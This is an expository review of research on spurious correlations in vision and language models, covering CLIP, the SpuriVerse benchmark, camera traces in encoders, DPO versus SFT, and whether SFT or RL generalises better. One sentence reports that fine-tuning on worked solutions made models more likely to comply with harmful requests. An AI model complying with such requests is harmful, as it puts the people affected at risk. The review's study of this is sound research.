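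CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and found that the diversity of the training images explained most of the gain in robustness. Training on captions instead of labels made little difference when the images came from ImageNet.

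A collection that wide probably includes many sketches, so sketches may not be OOD for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the web images most similar to the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to them than ImageNet's training images are. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted the images by style and trained CLIP models without examples of the test style. Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared.

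The two results are compatible, because removing the closest matches can leave plenty of other sketches in the data. Training on sketches helps a model classify them, but this improvement doesn't show that the model relies less on spurious features in general, or that it will handle a style missing from its training data.

### SpuriVerse

Nobody can list all the spurious correlations in billions of web pages and images. In 2025, Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead:

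1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It answered 11,225 incorrectly.
2. GPT-4o then looked for mistakes that a spurious feature could explain and suggested what the feature might be. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers kept 194.
3. For each question, an image generator produced ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all 20. For a question about the weather, for example, the feature might be an umbrella on a sunny day.
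4. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones that contain the feature. In the most common cases, a prominent object distracts from the one in question (37.1%) or an object suggests another that usually accompanies it (33.1%).

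The last step tests whether the feature causes the mistake, but the 30-point threshold is only three images out of ten. If a feature has no effect and each model gets a random half of the images right, a given model will reach the threshold about 13% of the time, and at least one of three will reach it about 35% of the time. So some of the 124 types may be chance patterns.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows some of the results, along with the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Guessing gives 40.7% accuracy.

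| Model | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |

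All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, but these scores exaggerate the problem. The original images are ones that GPT-4o got wrong, so its score is necessarily low, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes.

The synthetic images are a fairer test, at least for models that weren't used to select them. Two such models, o3 and o4-mini, scored about 50% on these images, compared with about 84% on ordinary questions. Even this gap may have causes other than the spurious feature, because the ordinary questions ask about different things. A better comparison would use the matching synthetic images without the feature, but the main results don't include them.

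Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gap between their accuracy on ordinary questions and on synthetic images was not always smaller. Accuracy on both rose by six or seven points between the 11B and 90B versions of Llama 3.2 (11 and 90 billion parameters), so the gap stayed at about 43 points. The gap also hardly changed between the two Qwen models. GPT-4o had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o-mini, at 35 points compared with 52. Size had a clearer effect on relational preference in Minegishi and colleagues' experiments, though there were exceptions. The newest models in the SpuriVerse comparison date from early 2025, so its scores don't describe the systems of 2026.

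### Warnings and further training

Yang and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they told it that the image might contain spurious features, and asked it to describe them and then answer without relying on them. The table gives accuracy on the original images.

| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
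|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

The warning raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two, so Yang and colleagues understate its effect when they describe prompting as ineffective. The models could evidently find the right answer more often than they did by default, but the best result was still only 11 points above guessing.

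Further training helped more. The researchers trained models on most of the 124 types and tested them on types they had held out, about 25 in all. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Further training on | Original images, unseen types | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
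| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

With about 25 test images, the gain from 35.2% to 45.6% amounts to fewer than three images. The gain from synthetic images is far larger, perhaps because there were ten times as many. It also carried over to real images.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the model had been using shortcuts there. But the model may instead have learned to reject whichever answer looks most obvious. That would raise accuracy on images chosen because the obvious answer is wrong and lower it on ordinary ones. Testing the model on images where the obvious answer is right, such as a person with an umbrella in the rain, would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to examine the whole scene should still get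 them right.

### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible to people, such as the traces left in an image by the camera model, exposure time or JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for other systems to use. A linear classifier could often predict these details from the vector.

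A matching task tested whether the camera also affects what an encoder recognises. Given a smartphone photograph, for example, the encoder had to find a photograph of the same subject taken with a digital camera. In one version, the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the first photograph, and in the other they came from a different kind. Accuracy differed between the two versions, so traces of the camera do affect the encoder's choices.

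The next experiment showed how training produces this sensitivity. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed a chosen proportion of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with randomly chosen settings. When the proportion was high, networks became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed with their class's setting. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes. They seem to have learned to use fine image traces in general.

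Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces than networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, even though ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images and about 20 times as many categories. The association between JPEG settings and class was also stronger in the larger set, at 0.067 compared with 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the difference is small and the training procedures differed.

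In web images, camera settings are correlated with topic. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues built three training sets of 6.4 million captioned images each, in which the association between camera settings and topic was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166, and trained CLIP-style networks on each. The network trained on the strongest association was the most affected by camera settings and the worst at recognising subjects, while the one trained on the weakest was the best at recognising them. So the correlations in the data mattered even when the amount of data stayed the same.

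Altering the training images can also help. When Stojnić and colleagues blurred, recoloured or greyed some of them, a network's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artworks and other renditions. Some of this gain may be unrelated to the camera, since grey training images resemble sketches. They also added a layer to trained encoders to hide the JPEG settings. This helped the most sensitive encoders most, but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions.

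### Spurious correlations in post-training

After learning from a broad collection of text, a language model usually goes through post-training on much narrower data. The narrower data can introduce spurious correlations that were weak or absent in the original text. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour good answers over bad ones.

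For an example answer a, the SFT loss is −ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference method, compares a with a rejected answer b:

−ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here π₀ is the model before this training, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the preferred answers contain dates and the rejected ones do not, making dates more likely reduces the DPO loss without improving the answers. SFT also teaches the model to write dates, but most of the SFT loss comes from the rest of the answer. This suggests that DPO should be more vulnerable than SFT to spurious features like dates.

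In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with two preference methods, DPO and KTO. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and trained 162 models across nine datasets and three sizes of Llama model.

The comparison partly fits the prediction for questions about a document. When the pattern was a keyword or a date, SFT typically reached 40% to 48% accuracy and the preference methods 30% to 34%. The preference methods did better in mathematics, where one pattern was the presence of words such as "the" or "in". Overusing these words is unlikely to make a solution wrong.

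However, a method can be more accurate overall and still suffer more from the spurious pattern. The change in accuracy between 10% and 90% is a better measure of that harm, and Shuieh and colleagues report sharper drops for SFT on the document questions, where its accuracy was higher. Accuracy on some other tasks stayed the same or rose. Every training set contained the pattern, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the 10% did. The effect of model size was inconclusive.

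### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that this leads to better generalisation than SFT. In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. Their navigation task used compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Other tests kept the rules the same but changed the images.

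| Task and change | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

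(The figures for new directions count individual steps.)

RL improved every score, though some of the gains were small, while SFT lowered every score. Every successful RL run started from a model that had already been through some SFT. Without SFT, the model's answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards. When SFT went on too long, RL could not restore accuracy under the new rules.

The failure under new rules looks like a shortcut. If a jack counts as 10 in every training example, the model can ignore the sentence that states its value. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation using the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Sokoban, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for "up", but the scoring accepted only the old ones. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 93%, so it had learned to ignore the instructions.

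They then varied the names during training, and in some versions included written reasoning in the example answers. The table shows the results for Sokoban. The harder puzzles have a larger grid and a second box.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves (average of three tests) | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 88% | 9% |
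| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning. Broader data therefore helps when it varies whatever will change when the model is used.

The comparison with RL is less conclusive. Lin and colleagues trained the SFT model on reasoning written by another model that they had already trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT model benefited indirectly from RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places, solving only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles with a Llama model. For each method, the researchers also chose the training checkpoint with the highest average test score, which tends to inflate the scores.

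RL used the same fixed prompts in Chu and colleagues' experiments, so why did it not produce the same shortcut? One possible reason is that it stops changing the model once its answers are good enough. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the question no longer changes the model. SFT keeps increasing the probability of the example answer even when the model already gets the question right, so the model has more opportunity to stop reading the rule and answer from habit. Chu and colleagues used a related method, PPO, and did not test this explanation.

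*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning creates many new internal features and suppresses many old ones, while reinforcement learning (RL) preserves most of the original ones. RL may therefore keep more of what the model learned from its broad initial training.

Other replies have questioned whether the SFT models in these comparisons were trained for long enough or on enough data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its scores in other subjects had risen only slightly or fallen. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 44.1% before training to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

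Repetition mattered as well as variety. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes through about 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Weaker models gained much less from the same data and tended to produce longer answers without better reasoning. Training on the worked solutions improved reasoning in new subjects, but it also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

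Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on more answers than SFT. Their RL run generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, while ordinary SFT used one. They matched the totals by giving SFT about 39,000 correct answers and 98,000 incorrect ones, and SFT then did about as well as RL on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, so here too the best SFT data depended on RL.

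The averages in this comparison may partly reflect how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options, several of the SFT models trained on the smaller datasets scored about 1%, well below guessing. They probably gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. RL raised the MMLU-Pro score from 9.2% to 45.7%, which accounts for 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

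Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too general. SFT on narrow data can produce a strong shortcut, but suitable data can prevent it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL in vision-language models. RL still has a practical advantage because the model produces suitable answers itself, whereas in SFT someone has to supply them.

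### Unfamiliar games

Most of these tests change a familiar task. ARC-AGI-3 instead places a model in small interactive games it hasn't seen before, without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The best score for a leading model at the March release was 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own system for managing context, the information available to the model at each step.

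The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence of progress on unfamiliar tasks. A model that could only repeat associations from its training data would do badly, because each game has its own rules. The test games are not public, which makes leaked answers unlikely, although developers can still train on similar games.

The same model produced both the 62.7% and the 99.9% results, so the model can't explain the difference. Many of its failures on the standard harness must have come from how the harness handled its context, which makes them weak evidence about spurious features.

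Success in these games doesn't show that a model avoids spurious features elsewhere. A player that follows a misleading colour can see that its move has failed and try something else, whereas a pneumonia detector gives its answer without such feedback. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't vary a suspected feature while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by making two versions of each game with identical rules, one where colours and shapes have their usual meanings (such as red for danger) and one where those meanings are reversed. If a model needed many more moves in the second version, it would be relying on the usual meanings, even if it eventually won both.
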